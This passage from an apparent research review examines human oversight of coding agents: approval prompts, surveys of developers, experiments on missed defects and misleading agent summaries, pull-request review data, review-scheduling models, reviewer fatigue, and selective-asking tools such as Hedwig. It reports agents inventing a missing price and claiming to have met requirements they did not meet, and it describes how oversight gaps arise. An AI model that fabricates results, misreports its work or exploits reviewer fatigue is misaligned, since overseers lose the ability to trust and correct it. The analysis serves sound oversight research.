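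The engineers Vorwerck interviewed all like auto mode but still approve some actions themselves. One at Gusto, a payroll software company, checks each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Another at Garner Health, a healthcare company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and the Nuro engineer reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. These are selected customers, so their experience is not typical, but their exceptions are sensible because they all concern actions that are hard to undo or that affect someone else.

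### Developers who check the code but not the actions

People who approve a command without reading it may still be careful with the code that the agent delivers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced, and 64 of those 105 (61%) said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 67% among developers who reviewed code less carefully, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

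The 61% can make respondents seem more careless than they were, because it counts anyone who often approved even one of seven types of action without close review. For any single type, between 21% and 36% of all respondents did so. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and highest for using the internet or connected services. Wu and colleagues also point out that approving quickly can be reasonable when the action is familiar or harmless.

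The pattern still matters, because careful code review cannot make up for approving actions without scrutiny. A command that deletes a database or sends a file to the wrong place may leave no trace in the code the developer later reads. Only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited what their agents did. Developers who inspected the changed lines of code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. Other review habits mostly made no clear difference.

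Knowing about the risks was not associated with more care either. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, though heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts than these adjustments capture. Warnings alone seem unlikely to make people more careful, but this association does not show that learning about incidents makes them less so.

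These answers are self-reports, and Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing those that were duplicate, incomplete or suspiciously fast. Results were similar across the two recruitment channels, which is somewhat reassuring. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of the testers approved the dangerous command, which suggests people may also overestimate how closely they read the prompts they say they review.

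### What would make developers grant more autonomy

Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy, and 175 people gave usable answers. Each answer could mention more than one thing.

| What developers wanted | Share of answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable work | 66% | The agent understands the project and checks its own results |
| Observable actions | 35% | The agent keeps a log that the developer can review |
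| Bounded access | 34% | The developer decides what the agent may read, change or delete |
| Reversible changes | 19% | The developer can cleanly undo a mistake |

At least one of access limits, logs and undo functions appeared in 59% of the answers. None of these requires a person to approve each action as it happens. Access limits take effect beforehand, while logs and undo functions let the developer check afterwards, when they choose.

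About 65% of developers still wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. When they stepped in themselves, 65% cited a misunderstood task or a wrong direction as a reason, and 34% cited a risky command. A prompt about a single command does little to prevent misunderstood tasks or wrong directions, because a harmless command can be part of work that nobody asked for.

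## Experiments on whether people notice an agent's mistakes

In experiments, people missed many mistakes that nothing pointed out to them, so a review of the finished code may not catch all the misunderstood tasks that permission prompts let through. In one study, participants fixed only 39% of the defects in code that had passed its automatic check, and they were usually confident about the defective code they handed over. In another, a clearer display of an agent's work made people more confident but did not help them catch more errors. These results support the view that having a person read every change gives limited assurance. Neither study tested whether a second agent would do better.

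### Code that passes its check and is still wrong

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent. Most participants rated their Python as intermediate. For each task, they read a brief that listed every requirement, then asked the agent to write one function. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The code had to pass an automatic check before they could hand it over, and the instructions warned them that this check covered only basic functionality.

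The researchers controlled what the agent produced, and each participant received each kind of output twice:

- correct code, which passed the check;
- a silent defect, meaning code that passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement;
- a visible failure, meaning code that failed the check, with a comment that exposed the problem.

One function had to merge overlapping class times in the same room. It had a silent defect that merged back-to-back classes, because it treated a class starting at 10:00 as overlapping one that ended at 10:00. Another function had to total each member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with one charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should be zero.

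Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed the error with back-to-back classes, so a different selection of defects could have produced a very different average. There is no comparable rate for visible failures, because participants could not hand over the code until the check passed. They readily recognised these failures, but the check had already flagged them.

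### Where the checking stopped

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got with each silent defect.

| How the attempt ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Checked only in general ways, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that was not the actual defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
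| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Two-thirds of the 43 misses came from people who never tested anything specific to the task. Once participants had produced evidence of the defect, they fixed it in 26 of 35 attempts. The main difficulty was therefore thinking of the right test. Some participants delegated that too, for example by copying the instructions to the agent and asking it to handle edge cases. Another participant noticed that the supplied example did not cover differences in letter case, tested an input that did, and saw the code fail.

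After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better. One said the feedback suggested there might be a trap in the questions. The feedback may have helped, as Berger and colleagues' comparison of earlier experiments would suggest, but practice may also explain some of the improvement.

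A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the difference may not hold up in a larger study.

Two-thirds of the agent's outputs were defective, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than developers whose agent is usually right. But nobody depended on the code, and one participant said the tasks didn't seem important enough to put much effort into. Developers also know their own projects better than participants knew these exercises. The 39% could therefore be too high or too low for ordinary work.

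### Confidence and other signs of careful review

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, and it barely changed after they saw their results. Skill mattered more, with beginners fixing 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no clear difference.

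People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. But a rating was useful mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, since some people rate themselves as thorough whatever they do.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap does not show that five more minutes of reading would have caught the other defects. They also spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it, which is consistent with stopping to read or think. A tool that treated frequent typing as a sign of careful review could rate the reviews that missed the defect above those that fixed it.

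The researchers also tracked participants' gaze with smart glasses and their heart and breathing with a watch. Participants made fewer eye movements overall on resolved tasks, but this pattern did not hold reliably when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures. The heart and breathing measures did not distinguish successes from failures either. Such signals cannot yet reliably identify inattentive reviewers.

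### Reading the record of an agent's steps

A reviewer can also look at how the agent reached its result. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well this works in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its tasks mostly involved finding information online, so the results are indirect evidence about code review, where a person can often run the program to test it.

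In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could follow the agent's log of steps and screenshots. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none reached the correct answer.

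Most participants found the log too long and repetitive. Several had doubts about what the agent was doing but decided not to check. One saw that the agent was not using the official website, which seemed to defeat the purpose, but trusted it anyway.

The second study tested three shorter displays on finished tasks, some of which had wrong answers:

- a flowchart of the agent's main steps;
- a written summary with links to the relevant screenshots;
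- a specification, which listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met them, and the assumptions it had made.

When the answer to a task was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the specification. They also took the longest with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so differences in task difficulty may partly explain the ranking.

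People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible plan but hides the step that went wrong. For example, an agent might have a good plan to look up ticket prices, multiply them by four visits and subtract the cost of the passes, but invent one of the prices. Removing the process altogether did not solve the problem, because some participants then could not follow how the agent had reached its answer.

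### A clearer display and the same missed errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full log, so that clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four finished answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
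|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers that participants accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row are calculated from the published averages. Participants missed the same number of errors with both displays. The small gain in accuracy with the new display came entirely from accepting two correct answers that they had rejected with the original one.

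People caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but the 95% confidence interval for that effect includes zero. The clearest change was that participants were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, though the interval for that effect only just excludes zero.

The display may have caused the extra confidence because it made the agent's claims quicker to find but didn't check whether they were true. The researchers wrote the notes by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Coding agents' summaries carry the same risk unless the ticks come from something independent of the agent, such as tests that a person wrote beforehand.

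### The argument for ending routine human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that people should stop inspecting every change. Code review is supposed to find defects, enforce a common style, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of changes, and Monperrus thinks agents can now do all of this more cheaply. In this view, requiring a person to review everything an agent writes is a dead end, because people approve code that looks plausible and cannot read as fast as agents write.

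The paper presents no new experiment. Its evidence comes from earlier work:

- Scores on SWE-bench rose from under 2% to more than 70% in about two years.
- Studies of language models as reviewers found their comments comparable to those of trained people in many cases.
- Research at Microsoft found that human reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and seldom catch deep errors in logic.
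- Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working time on review.

This evidence is uneven. SWE-bench measures whether an agent can fix a known problem, not whether it can find an unknown one in someone else's change. Monperrus claims that people approve agents' code with little scrutiny, but cites a 2015 paper, which predates coding agents. Dissanayake and colleagues provide better support for this claim, but their participants still fixed 39% of the defects that the automatic check had missed.

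Whether reviewing every change is worth the time depends on how often agents make mistakes. As an invented example, suppose careful review takes five minutes per change and catches 39% of silent defects. If 10 in every 100 changes contain a silent defect, reviewers spend about two hours for each one they catch. If only 1 in 100 does, they spend about 21 hours. Reviewing everything therefore becomes harder to justify as agents improve, except where a single defect would do a great deal of damage.

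### What tests and agent reviewers can miss

A reviewer may need to know what the code is for to notice some mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments in which AI models reviewed five Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude caught every textbook error, such as a loop that stops one step too early, in every run. When the models had no specification, they caught bugs that only someone who knew the business rules would recognise between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the bug and the model.

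Five functions per experiment are too few to give reliable rates, but the pattern is plausible. The error with back-to-back classes, which only one person in 12 fixed, resembles the textbook errors that Claude always caught, so an agent reviewer might well have done better on it than the participants. But no reviewer can tell that code gets a refund policy wrong without knowing the policy, and often only a person knows it. Writing the policy down would give the agent the same knowledge, so this is a stronger reason to ask people for clear requirements than to ask them to read every line.

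Agent reviewers also miss problems for other reasons. *The End of Code Review?* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the review agents tested on the c-CRAB benchmark together handled only about 40% of real review tasks, though newer models may do better. Monperrus suggests requiring several independent agents to agree before a change goes through. In practice, the reviewing agent often comes from the same company as the agent that wrote the code, and two models from one company may share the same blind spots. In the data from *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), Copilot's own review bot wrote 91% of the bot reviews on Copilot's pull requests.

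Maintainability is harder to test, because code can work today and still be difficult to change next year. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) finds that agents' code can affect later maintenance and calls for evaluations that measure more than task completion. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them understanding the code less well. Most of the advantage disappeared when they had to extend the program without the agent. Monperrus proposes that agents write an explanation with each change, though this helps only if someone reads it.

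The last objection concerns accountability. Monperrus accepts that a named person should approve regulated code, high-risk changes, new architecture and any change that depends on requirements unavailable to any agent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) argues that the way a team works should support human understanding as well as produce correct code. Required approval does not guarantee that understanding, since many of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants formally approved code whose faults they had not understood. It is reasonable to make someone answerable for a change, but that person does not necessarily have to read every line.

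Of the well-known developers quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), one still reviews every line and takes responsibility for how the code runs in production, while another no longer reads much code. Monperrus keeps human approval for risky changes, so the remaining disagreement is largely about which changes are routine.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

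Public records show how reviewers treat agents' code in practice. Li and colleagues collected AIDev, a dataset of 456,535 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub by June 2025. They compared 7,122 of these with 6,628 that people had opened in the same projects, each of which had more than 500 stars (a rough measure of popularity). The third column leaves out pull requests that were still open.

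| Author | Merged, of all | Merged, of those decided | Median time from opening to merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 83% | 3.9 hours |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 75% | 0.3 hours |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 62% | 6.9 hours |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 71% | 2.4 hours |
| Devin | 48.9% | 50% | 2.2 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 54% | 17.2 hours |

Maintainers merged a smaller share of every agent's pull requests than of people's. The gap is considerably narrower for Copilot and Cursor if undecided pull requests are left out. The figures for Claude Code and Cursor come from only 101 and 144 pull requests, and Watanabe and colleagues found a much higher merge rate in a different sample of Claude Code pull requests. Maintainers merged 61% of the 11,048 closed agent pull requests in a later selection from AIDev, described in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026).

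These times run from the opening of a pull request to its merging, so they include waiting and do not measure how long anyone spent reading. Codex's median of 18 minutes may reflect easier work, since 21% of its pull requests changed documentation, compared with 8% of those written by people. Developers may also have merged their own agent's change as soon as it arrived.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars. About 61% received no review, 23% received reviews only from AI, and a person took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. Developers may also have read code without leaving a review, which these figures would not count.

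In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a person reviewed 30% of the agents' and 31% of the people's. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with fewer than 2% of those on people's.

Human review of agents' code may since have become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near 14%, the typical share for people's pull requests, by early 2026. *Habituation at the Gate* seems to show the opposite trend, because reviewers who had seen more of agents' code wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Both trends could be real, since the first study measured whether anyone reviewed a change and the second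 measured how much reviewers wrote. The second study also used data from the first seven months of 2025, before most of the change that Agarwal and colleagues observed.

These findings depend on how researchers define a review. Agarwal and colleagues report that 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues also found fewer comments on agents' pull requests, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found more.

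Merge rates are an even weaker guide to whether reviewers notice mistakes. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that characteristics of the person or agent submitting a change were the dominant influence on whether it was merged. A high merge rate can result from good code, a trusted contributor or a careless reviewer. To help separate these explanations, researchers could track how many merged changes later needed repairs, and compare changes reviewed by a person with similar ones reviewed only by an agent.

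## Models of where to place a limited number of checks

A developer who can't read everything an agent produces has to choose when to check. Mathematical models suggest reviewing early and then at longer intervals, and sending a person fewer requests than a cautious tool would. In a worked example, though, the exact timing matters much less than having a few reviews spread over the task. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, and none from developers at work.

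### The cost of a review schedule

Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, consider an agent that builds something in *T* stages, such as the modules of a program. The person knows what the result should be, but the agent has only an initial description. The person reviews the work at *K* of the stages. After each review, the agent revises what it has made so far and continues. The best schedule *S*, meaning the set of stages at which the person reviews, minimises

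*J*(*S*) = *L*(*S*) + the sum of *c*(*s*) over every reviewed stage *s*

*L*(*S*) is the expected misalignment, which adds up the squared difference between each finished stage and what the person wanted. The cost *c*(*s*) is the effort of reviewing the work at stage *s*. The theory assumes that the agent always makes the best guess its information allows, and it rests on five further assumptions:

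- The agent's drafts since the last review do not affect what the person wants from later stages.
- The error in a new stage depends only on how many stages have passed since the last review.
- That error grows with every further stage.
- A review and the revision that follows cut the error in the stages since the previous review to a fixed fraction, *κ*.
- A later review costs more, because there is more to read.

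### Why the gaps should grow

If reviews cost nothing, the gaps between them should be as equal as possible. Suppose the error is 1 unit in the first stage after a review, 2 in the next, and so on. Two gaps of three stages produce 6 + 6 = 12 units of error, while gaps of two and four stages produce 3 + 10 = 13.

The time reviews take changes this balance. An extra stage before the first review delays every review and makes each one longer, while an extra stage just before the last review lengthens only that one. It therefore helps to shorten the early gaps and lengthen the later ones. Luo and Ding's nonuniformity principle, which they prove for every optimal schedule, is that each gap between reviews is at least as long as the one before it. The principle does not cover the stretch after the last review. Equal gaps also satisfy it, so even spacing can still be best when reviews are quick.

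If the cost of reviewing rises steeply enough from stage to stage, the theory places all *K* reviews at the first *K* stages.

### Ten stages and three reviews

The table below uses a simple version of the model with Luo and Ding's example numbers. An agent works through ten stages, and the error grows by 1 unit per stage since the last review. A review leaves 20% of the error (*κ* = 0.2) and costs 0.4 units for each stage produced so far, so reviewing at stage 9 costs 3.6 units.

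| Stages reviewed | Misalignment | Review cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 0 | 55.0 |
| All ten | 2.0 | 22.0 | 24.0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 28.6 | 2.4 | 31.0 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 7.0 | 9.6 | 16.6 |
| 3, 6 and 9 (even spacing) | 4.6 | 7.2 | 11.8 |
| 1, 4 and 9 (the theory's choice) | 5.4 | 5.6 | 11.0 |

The schedule that the theory favours has gaps of one, three and five stages, and their errors add up to 1 + 6 + 15 = 22 units. The reviews reduce this to 4.4, and the unreviewed stage 10 adds 1. The review effort is 0.4 × (1 + 4 + 9) = 5.6. Compared with even spacing, this schedule leaves slightly more misalignment but requires less reading.

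The better spacing gains only about 7%, whereas three evenly spaced reviews cut the total by 79% compared with no review. The exact number of reviews also matters little, since the best schedule has a total of 11.2 with two reviews and 11.4 with four. A developer who picks a sensible number of reviews and spreads them out therefore gets nearly all the benefit.

Because the model takes the number of reviews, *K*, as given, it can also schedule reviews that are not worth doing. With three reviews, it places all of them at the start once the review cost per stage rises from 0.4 to more than 6.6 units. At that level, the three reviews and the remaining errors cost about 68 units, compared with 55 for no review at all.

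### Experiments in which a model played the reviewer

Luo and Ding tested five schedules of three reviews, and no review, on two kinds of task. In one, an agent wrote related-work sections for 40 research papers from their titles and abstracts. In the other, it built ten web pages from short requests. A language model played the human reviewer and gave feedback at the scheduled stages. It could see the published section or a design document, which the agent could not. The same model then scored the results from 1 to 10.

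| Stages reviewed | Related work: score | Related work: tokens read | Web pages: score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4 and 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 |

Luo and Ding conclude that the results agree with the principle, because the schedules with the best trade-off between quality and cost have gaps that never shrink. This is a weak test because four of the five schedules meet that condition, including the one they label uniform, which has gaps of two, three and three stages. Only the schedule with all its reviews at the end does not meet it, and on the writing task that schedule scored almost the same as the best one.

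The five scores on the writing task lie within 0.2 of each other, with standard errors between 0.12 and 0.18, so timing made little detectable difference to quality. The early schedules look better mainly because early drafts are shorter. Bunching the reviews at either end did worse on the web pages than spreading them out. Reviews at stages 1, 4 and 9 scored lower than the nearly even schedule, but the order of the middle three schedules is uncertain because there were only ten pages.

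Luo and Ding also show that the formula can produce the winning schedule for each task, with *κ* = 0.2 for the writing and 0.7 for the web pages. However, they found values that match the winners after the fact. An experiment that measured *κ* first, used it to predict which schedule would win, and had people do the reviewing would be a real test of the theory.

### Reading only what changed

The case for growing gaps between reviews depends heavily on the assumption that later reviews take more effort. Developers usually read only the lines changed since their last review. The total amount of reading then depends only on when the last review happens, and even spacing is again best under the other assumptions. Growing gaps make more sense for work that a person has to recheck as a whole, such as a design document or the behaviour of a finished application.

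Fixed costs also favour regular checks. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses automatic checks that each cost the same. If a check finds an error, the agent redoes the whole segment. The best interval is roughly the square root of the product of a check's cost, measured in steps, and the average number of steps between errors. If a check costs as much as four steps and the agent makes an error every 100 steps on average, it should run a check about every 20 steps. A person's review also has a fixed cost, the interruption.

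A model of users' time has been tested with people, though not on programming. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people deal with agents' mistakes. The participants typically checked whether the result was right, searched the steps from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. An early error can take a long time to fix this way, because the agent may have to redo everything after it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps without an error about 60% of the time.

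Zhou and colleagues' model adds up the expected time for each part of this process and picks the checkpoints that minimize the total. Each step can have a different chance of failure, so the model can place checks around the steps most likely to go wrong instead of in a fixed pattern. In their experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 13.5% less time with checkpoints along the way than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the checkpoints.

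The experiment supports having some checks before the end. It did not compare the calculated positions with evenly spaced ones, so it can't show that the calculation helped. The model assumes that the user doesn't know the task well and can clearly tell whether the work is correct. Developers often know their project well enough to go straight to a likely fault, and they can run tests to find it.

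### Requests that use up attention

The models so far assume that a reviewer is equally reliable at every check. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption and treats attention as a budget that each request draws on. An automated guard scores every action by an agent for risk. It allows those below a threshold and refers the rest to a person. The person's chance of catching a dangerous action at request number *ℓ* is

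*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before their attention starts to fail. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, but the chance of catching one falls to 60% at the 45th and to 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this formula to 125 coding-agent actions, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server. Turan had labelled 83 of them by hand as needing approval or blocking. The table shows the share of those dangerous actions that the guard or the tired reviewer allowed.

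| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, referring everything lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions, compared with about 35 when the guard refers 64% of all actions. For any single action, a tired reviewer is still better than none, with a 20% chance of catching a dangerous one. Referring everything does worse because requests about harmless actions use up the reviewer's attention before dangerous ones arrive. In this model, extra requests would do no harm if the reviewer could see the riskiest ones first. But an agent usually needs an answer before it can continue, so requests arrive in the order the agent reaches them.

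Turan simulated the fatigue on scored data, with no human participants, and acknowledges that the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire. The formula also assumes that reviewers are perfect before they tire, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. With such reviewers, referring fewer actions would help much less than the model predicts. The 64% setting is also unsuitable for ordinary work, because Turan chose hard cases and two-thirds of them were dangerous.

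Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. They trained a system to decide which images to classify itself and which to pass to a simulated expert. The expert's accuracy improves during a short warm-up and then declines. In one version, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. The system tracks how many cases the expert has handled and stays within a set workload. It was more accurate than methods that ignore fatigue, though the simulation was designed around fatigue.

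If the warm-up also occurs in developers, coding agents that ask very rarely could get worse answers, because someone who has not looked at a project for hours may judge the first request badly. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Turan measured this effect in people.

### Whether checkpoints harm the agent

Frequent checkpoints might also make the agent's own work worse. In *The Intervention Penalty*, Ramirez and Plajutin (2026) compare them to micromanagement, which can make employees perform worse. They model the penalty with a formula and a simulation, in which how often a person intervenes may predict declining performance better than the remaining differences in the agents' ability. They conclude that capable agents should govern themselves within a set structure rather than have a person oversee each action.

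A simulation can show what would follow if interruptions degrade an agent's work, but not whether they do. Testing this requires a trial in which the same agent attempts the same tasks with different numbers of checkpoints and a person gives the same information each time. Otherwise, as in the companies' usage records, tasks that are going badly will get more interventions, and the interventions will look harmful.

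### A model that checks 4% of the steps

The clearest result on selective checking comes from a study in which a model, rather than a person, did the checking. *SWE-Verifier* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent based on the model MiniMax-M2.7 on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. At each checked step, the agent proposed five next actions instead of one, and the same model, acting as a verifier, picked the best.

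| Steps checked | Share of steps | Problems solved | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00× |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32× |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39× |
| Steps that finish off the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29× |

Checking 4% of the steps, about two per problem, matched checking all of them at a little over half the cost, not counting the separate model that identified the finishing steps. The cost difference is clear, but the scores are too close to support Zou and colleagues' conclusion that it matters which steps an agent checks. The targeted schedule scored 76.6% and the regular one 75.0%, a gap of eight problems out of 500. Each checked version ran only once, and the score without any checks varied by about 1.4 points between runs.

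Zou and colleagues then trained a small model, SWE-Verifier, to decide when to compare alternatives and which one to choose. It checked 3.4% of the steps and raised the share of problems solved from 75.5% to 77.2% at 1.09 times the original cost. With a different agent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share rose from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost. These gains are averages over repeated runs and are only slightly larger than the variation between runs.

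One of their variants looks like an intervention penalty. The agent solved only about 70% of the problems when it knew that a verifier would choose among its proposals and had to make them diverse. Its transition from exploring the code to fixing it changed, and having to produce alternatives apparently disrupted the work. Checking every step without telling the agent did no harm, so the cause was the extra demand on the agent rather than the frequency of checks.

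These results may not carry over to people. A verifier's checks do not get worse with fatigue, and a developer can keep working while it runs. The costs also cover only computing, not the time a person would spend on each check. If a person checked every step, the cost would be far more than 2.32 times the agent's, which strengthens the case for checking selectively.

But skipping checks may also do more harm when the checker is a person rather than the verifier. The verifier knows nothing about the task that the agent doesn't, so it can only choose better among actions the agent could already propose. A developer can supply a requirement that nobody wrote down, and the agent could build the wrong thing if it doesn't consult the developer when that requirement matters. Among the fixed rules that Zou and colleagues tried for choosing which steps to check, checking the finishing steps scored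 highest, though only narrowly. Luo and Ding's theory, in which the reviewer knows things the agent does not, favours an early first review. A developer may need to check the direction early and check again before the agent declares the work finished. Tools such as Hedwig choose when to check while the agent works, instead of following a fixed schedule.

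## Hedwig and other tools that ask for a person selectively

Several research tools decide, while a coding agent is working, whether it should stop and ask a person. Studies report that agents using these tools follow instructions better or solve a few more tasks, but none measured whether developers spend less time. Hedwig, an agent that learns when to ask from a developer's approvals and refusals, has been tested only with invented developers. The closest evidence from real software work comes from Meta, where automated checks approve low-risk changes and people review the rest. The automatically approved changes caused far fewer problems than the others, but Meta had selected them for being safe.

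### What experienced users wanted

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) begins with a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. The paper does not report what the other eight preferred. The most common worries were subtle bugs that pass review (13 people) and losing their own understanding of the code (12). Having the agent ask less often does not help users understand the code and may make that problem worse.

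The larger survey by Wu and colleagues supports adjusting an agent's autonomy to the developer. Its 203 respondents rated how much autonomy they give agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. A single autonomy setting for all testing work would therefore suit few people. One setting per person may not be enough either, because most of the remaining 70% could come from individual developers treating particular activities differently, though it could also come from imprecise ratings.

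### How Hedwig decides whether to ask

Hedwig runs in the terminal and uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the agent proposes an action, such as editing a file, ordinary program code outside the language model evaluates it:

1. Hedwig checks the developer's hard constraints, such as a ban on writing to the folder that holds production settings.
2. It scores the action between 0 and 1 from 13 features. These include the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, whether it touches security, how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions, and how confident the model says it is.
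3. It compares the score with two thresholds. In the published demonstration, an action above 0.90 goes ahead silently. An action between 0.20 and 0.90 also goes ahead, but Hedwig flags it for inspection afterwards. Below 0.20, the agent stops until the developer answers.

The score comes from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*), where *z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₃*x*₁₃

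Each *x* is a feature, each *w* is the weight on that feature, and *b* is a constant. After every decision, Hedwig adjusts the weights slightly, so an approval raises the score of similar actions and a refusal lowers it. Suppose a change to a public function starts with *z* = −1.5. Its score is 0.18, so Hedwig asks for approval. If a few approvals raise *z* to −1.3, the score becomes 0.21 and Hedwig makes the next such change without asking. Hedwig keeps separate weights for each project.

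A threshold of 0.20 is surprisingly low. If the score is the chance that the developer would approve a change, this threshold lets through a change that the developer has a 75% chance of refusing. Asking is worthwhile when the chance of refusal multiplied by the harm of an unwanted change exceeds the harm of an interruption, so a threshold of 0.20 is right only if an interruption is 80% as bad as an unwanted change. Yet Shukla and colleagues estimate that an unnecessary check-in takes about two seconds and argue that a missed one is worse. However, the score may not be an accurate probability, and the developer can still find the flagged change by going back to read it later.

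### Two sessions with Hedwig

The demonstration uses a small Python program for managing tasks. Shukla and colleagues loaded 14 invented decisions beforehand to give the scoring some history.

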